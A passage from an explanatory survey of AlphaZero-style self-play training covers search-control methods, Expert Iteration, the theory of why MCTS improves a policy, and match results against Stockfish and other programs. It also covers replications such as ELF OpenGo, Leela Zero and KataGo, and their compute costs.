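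A program can also vary where its games begin. AlphaZero always starts from the opening position, so unusual positions are rare in its data. Go-Exploit (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) restarts some games from stored positions picked at random. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, found that this helped early in training but not later. They suggest that by then the network already plays most random positions well.

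Their own method favours positions with high regret, those after which the search's evaluations differed most from the eventual result. On 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, it finished on average 77 Elo above AlphaZero's standard training and 89 above Go-Exploit. They also continued training a strong 9×9 Go network that had been winning 69.3% of its games against KataGo. Standard training raised this to 70.2%, a change within the margin of error, while the new method raised it to 78.2%. This is better evidence than the early gains elsewhere because the starting network had almost stopped improving. Braun's program uses random openings for half of its games and stored positions for the rest, but he did not measure what either contributes.

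### Which network plays, and which games it learns from

A training update can make the network worse, and a worse network would generate worse data. AlphaGo Zero therefore tests the network after every 1,000 training steps. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it in self-play only if it wins more than 55% of them.

Chance alone moves the score of a 400-game match by about 2.5 percentage points, so an equally strong network would rarely pass. Many real improvements would fail too. A network 20 Elo stronger should score about 53% and pass roughly one time in five. AlphaZero drops the test and always plays with the latest weights. Braun does the same for ordinary updates and uses matches only to decide when to switch to a larger network. Neither Silver and colleagues nor Braun compared training with and without the test, so its value remains uncertain, but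 AlphaZero learned without it.

The training data also changes slowly. AlphaGo Zero draws its examples evenly from a window of the most recent 500,000 games, or 20 rounds of 25,000 games each. Neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical, so a wide window helps by mixing positions from many games and many versions of the network. If the window is too wide, the network trains on searches by much weaker versions of itself. Braun's window starts at 600,000 positions, so that the worst early play drops out quickly, and grows towards 20 million. His program also waits for new games when training gets ahead of self-play, which limits how often it reuses each position.

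Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier work on self-play had suggested. In the Connect Four training curves in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), however, the policy loss falls quickly and then oscillates, and the value loss spikes throughout training. These findings are compatible because the loss measures how closely the network's predictions match targets that change as the games change, so it can rise while the program gets stronger.

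### Expert Iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), at University College London, independently arrived at the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, and called it Expert Iteration, or ExIt. A neural network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate a tree search, the "expert", and then guides the expert's next searches. Their first version, which had no value network, appeared after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper came out.

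The researchers used roughly 1/100,000 of AlphaGo Zero's computation and a smaller game, Hex on a 9×9 board. Players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. The small scale let the researchers test parts of the self-play training loop separately.

"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" began with plain MCTS, using 10,000 simulations per move, random playouts and RAVE. The search chose moves in 100,000 positions, each from a different game so that the examples would not resemble one another. The paper then compared two networks, one trained to predict only the move the search chose and the other to match the full distribution of visits. They predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network trained on the full distribution was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger. If a search splits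 its visits 52 to 48 between two good moves, a target that names only the winner treats the other good move as no better than a blunder. With the full distribution as the target, the network is penalized only slightly for confusing the two.

Another 300,000 examples added 120 Elo. Playing without any search, the network then won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it had learned from.

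Anthony and colleagues next added the network's policy to the search, as a bonus for moves to which the network gave high probability. The guided search won 97% of its games against plain MCTS. Because calling the network made the search about half as fast, they also gave plain MCTS twice as many simulations, and that version won only 56% of its games against the original. The learned policy added about 600 Elo points, and doubling the simulations added about 40.

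Anthony and colleagues also compared ExIt with REINFORCE, the search-free method that had improved AlphaGo's imitation network by rewarding wins. Both methods started from the best network of the earlier experiments and used the same network design. ExIt learned faster for the same number of network evaluations, improved at every round, and varied little across its five runs. They attribute this stability to the search, which explores many replies to each move and so does not overfit to one opponent. Keeping earlier data also helped. Versions that added a small batch of new moves to a growing or rolling collection clearly beat one that started each round with a new dataset.

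Adding a value network brought another large gain. Playing enough games with full search to train it would have taken too much compute, so its training positions were labelled with the results of fast games that the apprentice played without search. AlphaGo Zero had enough compute to use the results of games played with search. By the end of training, the network without search was stronger than the full search had been at earlier stages.

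The final ExIt program played MoHex 1.0, which has a hand-made method for proving that certain moves are inferior. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. ExIt won 75.3% of games when both programs used 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when only MoHex's were raised to 100,000. ExIt was probably not the best Hex program of its day. Its 75.3% score corresponds to a lead of about 190 Elo over MoHex 1.0, while the newer MoHex 2.0, which was not available to play, was about 250 Elo stronger than 1.0 on an 11×11 board.

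Anthony and colleagues describe the program as trained tabula rasa, and it did learn without human games, but it had more help than AlphaGo Zero. The network first imitated plain MCTS, then guided the search with a policy alone, and only later added a value estimate. They say this warm start saved a great deal of computation but was not essential. The network's input was also partly hand-designed. Two of the input's six layers showed the black and white stones, and the other four marked which stones were already connected to each edge. In Hex, a chain connected to both of a player's edges wins, so these four layers helped the network recognise a win. AlphaGo Zero's network received only the stones, the recent moves and whose turn it was.

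## Why should copying the search improve the policy?

Training the network to copy the search policy helps only if that policy plays better than the network alone. The standard explanation for why it should play better is based on *policy iteration*, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Evaluation works out how good each position is when both sides keep following the current policy, and improvement then shifts the policy towards moves that lead to better positions.

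Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B. If both sides follow the current policy afterwards, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.2. The policy plays A 80% of the time and B 20%, so the position is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Playing B more often raises that number.

The gain carries over to the whole game. From every position, a player who uses the improved policy for one move and then returns to the old one does at least as well as with the old policy alone. That includes the position after the first move, so using the improved policy for two moves cannot hurt either. Repeating the argument extends the result to the end of the game. This is the policy improvement theorem, and it assumes that the opponent's play stays the same. Self-play changes both sides at once, so this assumption does not hold.

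Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, describe the search as the improvement step in AlphaZero's loop, because it concentrates simulations on the moves with the highest average values. They describe training on the results of games played with the search as the evaluation step, because those results depend on the improved policy. They add that this works only if the search's value estimates are accurate enough. In the example, the estimates can be inaccurate as long as the search still rates B above A. If it rates B below A, copying the search makes the network worse.

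### What the visit counts approximate

The simplest way to improve the policy would be to play B every time. AlphaZero's search moves only part of the probability to B, and the amount depends on the number of simulations. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) worked out this relationship in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*.

For a move with average value Q, prior P and n of the N visits so far, the PUCT score is Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n). A move's *visit share* is n/N. Dropping the 1 from the denominator, which matters little once a move has many visits, turns the score into

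$$Q + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}} \cdot \frac{P}{n/N} \;=\; Q + \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{prior}}{\text{visit share}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The bonus therefore depends on whether a move's share of the visits is above or below its prior. Its weight λ halves each time the number of simulations quadruples. Grill and colleagues keep the 1 by counting one extra visit for every legal move, and their λ also shrinks as 1/√N once the simulations far outnumber the moves.

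Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a short way to see where this leads. Each simulation shrinks the bonus of the highest-scoring move, so the scores level out over a long search. If every score equals the same number u, then Q + λ · P/π = u for each move, where π is the move's visit share. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda \, P(a)}{u - Q(a)}$$

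Only one value of u above the highest Q makes these probabilities add up to 1, and a computer can find it in a few steps.

The same formula solves an optimisation problem. Among all possible policies π, it gives the one that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(P, \pi)$$

The first part is the expected value of playing π. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior. KL(P, π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds up P(a) · log(P(a)/π(a)) over the moves. It is zero when the two policies agree and infinite if π gives zero probability to a move that has some probability under the prior. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one move to another gains nothing, so every move must have the same marginal benefit, Q + λ · P/π, which is the PUCT score.

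In the example, the prior is (0.8, 0.2) and the values are (0, 0.2). With c = 1 and 100 simulations, λ is 0.1, and u must satisfy 0.08/u + 0.02/(u − 0.2) = 1. The solution, u ≈ 0.2306, gives A a probability of 0.35 and B 0.65. The next table repeats the calculation for other search lengths.

| Simulations | λ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (prior) | – | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
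| 25 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 800 | 0.035 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.19 |

After 100 simulations, moving the policy further, to (0.04, 0.96), would raise the expected value from 0.13 to 0.19 but the penalty from 0.04 to 0.21. A longer search has a smaller λ, so its policy can move further from the prior.

Visit counts are whole numbers, so they can only approximate this ideal policy. Grill and colleagues proved that PUCT never picks a move that already has more than its ideal share of visits. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so at least one move must be at or below its ideal share, and that move scores at least u. PUCT picks the highest-scoring move, which must therefore also score at least u, and only moves at or below their ideal share can do so.

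If the ideal policy stayed fixed during the search, no move's visit share would differ from its ideal share by more than (k − 1)/(k + N), where k is the number of legal moves and N is the number of simulations. For two moves and 100 simulations, the limit is about 0.01. PUCT with these fixed values gives A 34 of its first 100 visits, close to the ideal 0.35. For the 362 moves of an empty Go board and 800 simulations, the limit is 0.31, which guarantees very little. The ideal policy also shifts as the search revises its values.

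Copying lets each short search build on the previous one. Suppose the network learns (0.35, 0.65) exactly and the values stay the same. A second search of 100 simulations starts from that prior and returns about (0.13, 0.87). A third returns (0.04, 0.96), the same result as a single search of 10,000 simulations starting from the original prior. In real training, the network copies imperfectly and the values change, but this accumulation is the basic reason 800 simulations per move can be enough.

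Swapping the two policies in the penalty also changes the solution, making each move's probability proportional to P · exp(Q/λ). The result after 100 simulations is almost the same, but after 10,000 the probability of A is below one in 100 million, compared with 0.04 under the original order. Frankston and Howard suspect that this formula lowers the probability of weak moves too much.

### When simulations are scarce

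Visit counts become a poor training target when the search is short. Five simulations can produce only visit shares of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. Every move the search did not try gets a share of 0, so training lowers its probability even though the search produced no information about it. With 16 simulations on an empty Go board, this happens to at least 346 of the 362 moves.

Visit counts also respond slowly to new information. Suppose A and B look equal for the first 90 of 100 simulations, so the visits follow the prior and split 72 to 18. Then the search finds a strong continuation for B, and B's value rises to 0.2. Even if all ten remaining simulations go to B, its share of the visits reaches only 0.28. The formula immediately gives B a probability of 0.65 because it uses the values directly.

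Grill and colleagues therefore replaced visit counts with the exact solution in the training target, the choice of moves in the game and the selection rule inside the tree. They tested the change on a smaller version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches with a learned model instead of given rules. They tuned its settings for the unmodified program.

In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the modified program learned faster than the original and finished well ahead when both used 5 simulations per move. Both did better with 50 simulations, and their scores were similar from about 24 upwards. On three of four simulated walking and running tasks, their final scores differed by less than 2%. On the fourth, the modified program scored 644 and the original scored 533.

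Grill and colleagues also tested each change separately on Ms. Pac-Man. With 5 simulations, most of the gain came from the new training target, as expected from their argument about coarse counts. With 50, it came from the new selection rule inside the tree. They suggest this is because positions deep in the tree receive few visits even in a long search. The tasks were all single-player, so the size of the gain may differ in Go or chess.

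### Improving with two simulations

Better use of the values does not help with moves that the search never visits. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the search makes the policy worse despite evaluating every visited move correctly. Three moves have values 0, 0 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its expected value is 0.2. A search with two simulations tries the two most likely moves, finds that both are worth 0, and plays one of them, which lowers the expected value to 0.

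AlphaZero's rule would also visit those two moves once each, so training would push the winning move's probability towards 0. The random noise that AlphaZero adds to its priors sometimes leads the search to try the third move, but it offers no guarantee, and it can make an already perfect policy worse.

Danihelka and colleagues instead randomly sample the moves to examine. They draw a random number for each move from the Gumbel distribution and add it to the logarithm of the move's probability. The move with the largest sum is an exact random draw from the policy. Taking the n largest sums gives n different moves, sampled from the policy without replacement.

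Suppose the random numbers for the three moves are 0.3, −0.2 and 1.0. The sums are −0.39, −1.40 and −0.61, so the search examines the first and third moves. It then adds σ(q) to each of these two sums, where q is the value it found for that move and σ is any increasing function, and plays the move with the higher total. If σ gives the values enough weight, the search plays the third move.

If the values are correct, this procedure cannot do worse than the policy on average. Without σ(q), the program would play the move with the largest sum, which is an ordinary draw from the policy. Adding σ(q) changes the choice only when another move overtakes that one, and the new move must have a higher value because it started with a smaller sum. So every draw gives a move at least as good as the one the policy would have played. This holds only if the program uses the same random numbers to sample the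 moves and to choose between them.

In the three-move example, the two sampled moves include the winning one about 49% of the time. With the paper's setting for σ, which multiplies values by more than 50, the program almost always plays the winning move when it is sampled. So two simulations raise the expected value from 0.2 to about 0.49.

In a real search, a move's value is an estimate that improves with more simulations, so the program has to decide how to divide its simulations among the moves. Danihelka and colleagues use *sequential halving*. With 200 simulations, the program samples 16 moves and splits the simulations into four phases of about 50. All 16 moves first get about 3 simulations each, and the program then drops the worse half. The remaining 8 get about 6 each, then 4 get 12, and the last 2 get 25. PUCT, by contrast, is designed to avoid simulating poor moves throughout the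 search. At the root, only the final choice matters, so a simulation of a bad move is not wasted if it helps to settle that choice.

The training target also had to change. The program uses an estimate of the position's value as the value of each unvisited move, so that the search result does not count for or against that move. The new probabilities are proportional to P · exp(σ(q)), the formula that Frankston and Howard thought too harsh on weak moves. Suppose σ leaves values unchanged and the search examined only the two worthless moves. The position's value is 0.2, and the new policy is about (0.48, 0.29, 0.23). The winning move's probability has risen, although the search never tried it, because the other two moves turned out worse than expected.

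Danihelka and colleagues made these changes to MuZero, calling the result Gumbel MuZero, and to AlphaZero. On 9×9 Go, they trained programs with 2, 4, 16, 32 or 200 simulations per move and evaluated them all with 800. Ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. Each setting had only two runs, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between learning and not learning at all.

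In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed to learn with 4 or fewer simulations, while Gumbel MuZero again learned with 2. Gumbel MuZero played the best of its sampled moves there without halving, so the sampling must account for the gain. But sampling too few moves can slow learning, as it did on 9×9 Go when a search with 200 simulations examined only 4 moves.

The Gumbel methods improve less on the originals when the search budget is larger. With 400 simulations per move on full-size Go, Gumbel MuZero matched or slightly exceeded MuZero, and Gumbel AlphaZero performed comparably to AlphaZero in chess. The new methods mainly make training possible with budgets too small for the original search.

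### Searching without visit counts

Frankston and Howard go further and stop using visit counts to steer the search. In their method, RMCTS, the program can lay out the whole tree before it calculates any improved policy, because the formula for π needs only the values and priors of the moves at one position.

At each position, the program uses one simulation to evaluate the position and divides the rest among the available moves in proportion to the prior. It works down the tree level by level, evaluating all positions at the same depth in one batch, which suits graphics chips. It then works back up, calculating the improved policy at each position and averaging the moves' values under that policy.

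Frankston and Howard use a one-player game to show why the upward pass matters. Going left ends the game with a score of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, between scores of −3 and 2. If the program averaged those two scores equally, going right would look worth −0.5 and it would go left. With about 500 simulations on each side, the improved policy at the second choice picks the 2 more than 99% of the time. Going right is then worth about 1.98, and the improved policy at the start goes right 98% of the time.

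On a desktop computer with one GPU, RMCTS searched a single Othello position with 1,024 simulations in 8.9 milliseconds, compared with 390 milliseconds for the standard method. Training searches many positions together, so the standard method can use batches too. With 64 positions and 256 simulations each, RMCTS was 3.7 to 8.2 times faster across Connect Four, Dots and Boxes, and Othello.

But RMCTS cannot send extra simulations to a move that turns out better than expected. In 64 Othello games with 256 simulations per move on each side, it lost to the standard search by an average of 4 discs. When Frankston and Howard gave RMCTS 512 simulations and left the standard search at 256, it won by an average of 7.2 discs in less than a tenth of the time.

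The RMCTS paper reports that networks trained with RMCTS become as good as those trained with the standard search in about a third of the time. The timings support a saving of roughly that size, but the paper gives no training curves, and the published matches cover only Othello. A search that follows the prior so closely may do worse in chess or Go, where the best move sometimes has a very low prior.

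### Where the guarantees stop

All these improvement results take the values as given. Suppose B is really worth −0.2 but the network rates it at 0.2, and the search never finds the error. After 100 simulations, the search policy is still (0.35, 0.65), and the position's true value falls from −0.04 under the prior to −0.13. With 10,000 simulations, it falls to −0.19. A longer search usually looks deeper and may correct the estimate, but if it doesn't reach the refutation, the extra simulations shift more probability to the bad move.

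Danihelka and colleagues saw a related problem in Beam Rider, an Atari game in which the player cannot observe everything that matters. Their program did worse when they increased σ so much that the values outweighed the prior. Boige and colleagues instead improved the values in MiniZero, an open-source implementation of AlphaZero. They replaced its value estimates with ones trained on their one-move targets and kept its policy network, search and number of simulations the same. This made the program stronger at Othello and 9×9 Go, so errors in the original values had been limiting its search.

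The network is another source of error. The improvement theorem requires the new policy to be no worse in every position, but all positions share the same weights, so an update that fits the network to one position can make its policy worse in another. If a program could store and evaluate every position exactly, policy iteration would solve any game that must end, working backwards from the final positions. Chess and Go have far too many positions for that.

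Researchers have proved convergence for simplified versions of the loop. Van der Wal showed in 1978 that the obvious extension of policy iteration to two players, which evaluates the current pair of policies and then improves both, does not always converge. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023) proved that adding lookahead to the improvement step makes it converge exponentially fast. The result applies to *discounted* games, including those in which players take turns. In a discounted game, a reward is multiplied by a factor below 1 for each step it lies in the future.

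In practice, a program learns values from sampled games. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved convergence when each round evaluates the policy from a single sampled run, though for one decision-maker instead of two players. The proof requires every state to have some chance of being the starting point, whereas AlphaZero always starts from the opening position. The proof also requires an exact search at least 30 steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.9, and at least 529 steps ahead with 0.99. AlphaZero does not discount results, so no amount of lookahead would satisfy this condition. The proof does not cover deep networks, and if a simple linear formula replaces the table of values, it guarantees convergence only to within some approximation error.

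Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Simultaneous AlphaZero*, come closer to the full loop, for discounted games in which both players move at the same time. After K rounds of search and training, they bound the average error of the values by

$$\rho^K \cdot (\text{starting error}) + \frac{1-\rho^K}{1-\rho} \cdot (\text{search error} + \text{fitting error})$$

where ρ is a number below 1. The starting error fades with more rounds, but the other errors build up. If ρ is 0.9 and the search and fitting errors add up to 0.01, the bound levels off at 0.1. The proof also requires the program to draw its training positions from a fixed distribution. In self-play, the mix of positions changes whenever the policy does, and Becker and Sunberg give no guarantee for the self-play version of their own program.

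## How strong did it become, and at what cost?

There is no proof that AlphaZero's full training loop works, so the evidence for it comes from how well the resulting programs play. DeepMind first tested AlphaGo Zero against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

### AlphaGo Zero's two runs

In its first training run, which lasted three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, using 1,600 simulations and about 0.4 seconds per move. Silver and colleagues found that after 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours the two programs played 100 games with two hours per side, as in the Seoul match, and AlphaGo Zero won all of them. It ran on one machine with 4 TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

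Much of that gap came from the network's design. To measure this, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games. AlphaGo Lee's design had separate policy and value networks made of plain convolutional layers. Switching to a residual network, in which each block of layers only adds a correction to its input, added more than 600 Elo. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The 100–0 score is therefore weak evidence of the effect of dropping human games.

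The second run used a network twice as deep and generated 29 million games over 40 days. In a tournament at five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 Elo, ahead of AlphaGo Master at 4,858, AlphaGo Lee at 3,739 and AlphaGo Fan at 3,144. Its 327-point lead over Master corresponds to an expected score of about 87%. In a separate match with two hours per side, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89 games to 11.

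Ratings like these need to include games against outside opponents. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo came out unrealistically high. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) show how this happens in *ELF OpenGo*, which describes Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero. They rated their program by matching each saved version against the one before it and adding up the gains. Comparing versions at shorter intervals gave a higher final rating for the same program. A second method, based on a tournament among all the versions, revealed a stretch of training in which the program got worse, which the first method had hidden.

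### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero's training used 5,000 TPUs to generate self-play games and, in the final paper, 16 newer TPUs to train the network. It took 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero first outperformed Stockfish after 4 hours and the shogi program Elmo after 2. Those 4 hours on 5,000 chips amount to 20,000 chip-hours, more than two years on a single chip.

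The first match against Stockfish, in 2017, had 100 games. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, and 25 of its wins came with the white pieces. Chess players were impressed but some doubted the conditions. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, published the reaction of Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who had several objections:

- Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its rules for spending extra time at critical moments.
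- The Stockfish version was a year old.
- It ran on more search threads than anyone had properly tested.
- Its hash table, the memory in which it stores positions it has already searched, was far too small for that many threads. Silver and colleagues had given it 64 threads and one gigabyte.

Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. He also called the "4 hours of learning" highly misleading, given the hardware behind it. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero was running on a Google supercomputer and Stockfish on something like a laptop, but AlphaZero played the match on a single machine with 4 TPUs. The thousands of chips were used for training.

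The 2018 paper addressed most of these points. The new match had 1,000 games, with three hours per side plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won matches against a January 2018 development version of Stockfish and a Stockfish with a strong opening book, as well as matches that started from the opening positions used in the 2016 championship. The chess news site chess24 judged the new matches much more rigorous.

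Romstad was partly right. Draws rose from 72% to 84%, and AlphaZero's lead, calculated from the match scores, fell from about 100 Elo to about 52. The longer time controls may explain some of that, since strong programs draw more often when they have more time. But AlphaZero won 155 games and lost only 6, so it was clearly the stronger program under the new conditions. The hardware question has no clear answer, because Stockfish could not use TPUs and AlphaZero was designed for them. Silver and colleagues estimated that one of these TPUs was roughly as fast as a Titan V, a graphics card that anyone could buy.

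In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo. With a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time it still won 46%.

In Go, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. It did this without the eightfold increase in data that AlphaGo Zero got from rotating and reflecting the board. Silver and colleagues wrote on DeepMind's website that AlphaZero had become the strongest player in history at chess, shogi and Go, but they reported no Go match against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, which had taken more than four times as many training steps.

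### Self-play against human games

In the AlphaGo Zero paper's comparison with imitation, the self-taught player needed less than a day to overtake an identical network trained on games from an online Go server. The numbers for predicting human play are less one-sided than that result suggests:

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
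| Self-taught, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 days, deeper | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-taught networks predicted fewer of the professionals' moves. They had better values in the last column, where lower is better, although the paper's main text states the opposite. If the table is right, a network that had never seen a human game was better at predicting who would win one.

The comparison is limited because the human-trained network learned from a fixed collection of mostly amateur games, with one result per game. To stop it from memorising those results, Silver and colleagues gave the value error a hundredth of its usual weight. The experiment therefore measures only what this amount of imitation can achieve.

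Tian and colleagues tracked how often their program's preferred move matched the one played in 1,000 professional games. Agreement levelled off at about 46% after 125,000 training batches, but the program kept getting stronger as training continued to 1.5 million.

### What it rediscovered

Through self-play, the programs found many of the same moves that people had found. In Go, a *joseki* is a standard sequence of moves in a corner. AlphaGo Zero found five common professional joseki during its three-day run. After 10 hours, the corner sequence it played most often included a weak move. After 47 hours, it most often played a corner invasion that professionals also play, and it later preferred a previously unknown variation. In chess, AlphaZero found and frequently played all 12 openings that appear more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games. In shogi, it often played one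 of the two most common human openings but rarely the other, departing from it on the first move.

Some of AlphaZero's play was less familiar. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, analysed thousands of its chess games for a book. Sadler described its pieces as swarming around the opponent's king. AlphaZero also seemed to put less weight on material than players usually do, and would give up pieces early for an advantage that appeared much later.

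Ladders, the capturing sequences that AlphaGo Zero learned late, remained a weakness in Facebook's program. Tian and colleagues tested it on 100 ladder positions throughout training. Its performance improved overall, but dropped each time they reduced the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) before recovering. It still made mistakes at the end of training, and raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations reduced them but did not eliminate them. Whether a ladder works often depends on a stone at the far side of the board. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points, are badly suited to such distant relationships and memorise particular cases instead.

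They also tested whether knowledge spreads backwards from the end of the game by comparing the program's choices in moves 1–60, 61–120 and 121–180 with those of a strong earlier model. The opening lagged behind, but the middle and last groups improved at almost the same rate, so the backward spread is weaker than the simple account predicts. They guess that the network quickly learns to judge easy positions at any stage of the game, then works on the hard ones.

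A program can play like a person without representing the game in a similar way, so some researchers have examined the network itself. McGrath and colleagues fitted simple formulas to predict human chess concepts from the activity in each layer of AlphaZero's network. The formulas predicted many concepts accurately once the network was trained, and they revealed roughly when in training and at what depth the concepts appeared. This shows that the network contains the information, but not that it uses the information to choose moves.

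In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned and people lacked. They searched its network for patterns, kept those that were rare in human play and could be taught to another network, and turned them into chess puzzles. Four grandmasters solved more of the puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions to similar ones. The study had only four players, and some of the gain could have come from practice with that kind of puzzle, but it is some evidence that people can learn these concepts.

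### Repeating the experiment

DeepMind did not release its trained networks, so other groups had to train their own. Few tried to do this for the original AlphaGo. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) attributes this mainly to the difficulty of obtaining the hundreds of thousands of expert human games the program had learned from. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, and groups soon began pooling their computers to reproduce it.

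The amount of computation was now the obstacle. DeepMind never disclosed how many machines generated AlphaGo Zero's games. At 0.4 seconds per move and about 200 moves per game, 4.9 million games played one at a time would take about 12 years. To finish them in about three days, roughly 1,500 games must have been running at once.

Facebook used 2,000 GPUs for self-play and another 8 for training in a 16-day run that produced about 20 million games. The project's best-known result, a 20–0 record against four of the world's top 30 professionals, came from an earlier prototype. The team had changed the prototype's code during training, so nobody could reproduce it. The final, reproducible model is about 150 Elo stronger than the prototype, which is good indirect evidence that it is superhuman too.

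Some of the team's findings filled gaps in DeepMind's papers. They trained two small networks for 12 hours on the same hardware, one with AlphaGo Zero's procedure and one with AlphaZero's, and the AlphaZero version won 100–0. The team attributes this to AlphaZero's continuous updates, which keep the machines from sitting idle until a new network passes a test match. They also found that learning suffered when the system produced well below 10 self-play games per training batch, probably because the network began to memorise the games. Their system produced 13 games per batch, and AlphaZero produced 30 for Go.

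Volunteers built the other major replications. Leela Zero, started by the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, collected self-play games from volunteers' computers, and Leela Chess Zero did the same for chess. Romstad had suggested in 2017 that a large volunteer network might be able to handle such training. Wu points out that Leela Zero's training data later included games by Facebook's stronger networks, so it was not a pure experiment. Companies also built replications, and Plaat lists Tencent's PhoenixGo among the programs based on AlphaGo Zero's design.

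### KataGo's savings

Wu built KataGo to reduce the computation needed for training. Its main run in 2019 used at most 28 GPUs for 19 days, or about 1.4 GPU-years, compared with about 74 for Facebook's run. KataGo beat Facebook's final model in 239 of 400 games when both ran 1,600 simulations per move. In two 400-game matches with equal time, it won 246 and 254 games.

| Run | Self-play games | Chips for self-play | Duration |
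|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | not disclosed | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 29 million | not disclosed | 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 5,000 TPUs | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 5,000 TPUs | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go (2017 run) | 21 million | 5,000 TPUs | 34 hours |
| ELF OpenGo | about 20 million | 2,000 GPUs | 16 days |
| KataGo, 2019 run | 4.2 million | up to 28 GPUs | 19 days |

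In the final AlphaZero paper, DeepMind replaced the 34-hour Go run with the 13-day one. Wu puts the compute for AlphaZero's main Go run at 41 TPU-years, but 5,000 TPUs running for 13 days would total 178 TPU-years. Compute comparisons with that run are therefore uncertain by a factor of about four.

Each game provides only one result to learn from, and several of KataGo's changes address this shortage. Shorter searches would produce more games and so more results, but a short search rarely improves on the network's own policy. KataGo therefore uses *playout cap randomisation*, which runs a full search of 600 simulations (later 1,000) on a quarter of the moves and a quick search of 100 (later 200) on the rest. Only the positions with a full search go into the training data.

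KataGo also gets more information from each result by training its network to predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board. Suppose Black loses because the network misjudged one corner. The loss alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership prediction is wrong only in that corner, so training corrects the network's judgment there.

Wu measured each technique's effect by leaving it out of a two-day run and calculating how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

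| Technique | Specific to Go? | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Playout cap randomisation | no | 1.37 times |
| Forced simulations, removed from the policy target | no | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling, which gives the network a summary of the whole board | no | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | no | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | yes | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific input features and endgame rules | yes | 1.55 times |

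The general techniques multiply to a factor of about 3.6 and the Go-specific ones to about 2.6. Together they explain a factor of 9 out of KataGo's roughly 50-fold gain over Facebook's program. Wu suspects that better engineering accounts for some of the rest, and that the two-day runs understate the gains because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the runs stopped. The "Go-specific" label is debatable for the ownership and score targets, since Wu argues that predicting the parts of a result should help in any task where the result is made up of parts.

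KataGo still learned from scratch, but its designers gave it more knowledge of Go than AlphaGo Zero had. Its input marks groups of stones with one, two or three liberties (adjacent empty points), areas that are permanently safe, and stones that an opponent can capture in a ladder. The other programs had to learn about ladders themselves, which they did slowly and imperfectly.

Total training compute soon rose again despite more efficient methods. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that KataGo's later networks took more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, about thirty times as many as the original run.

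### How strength grows with computation

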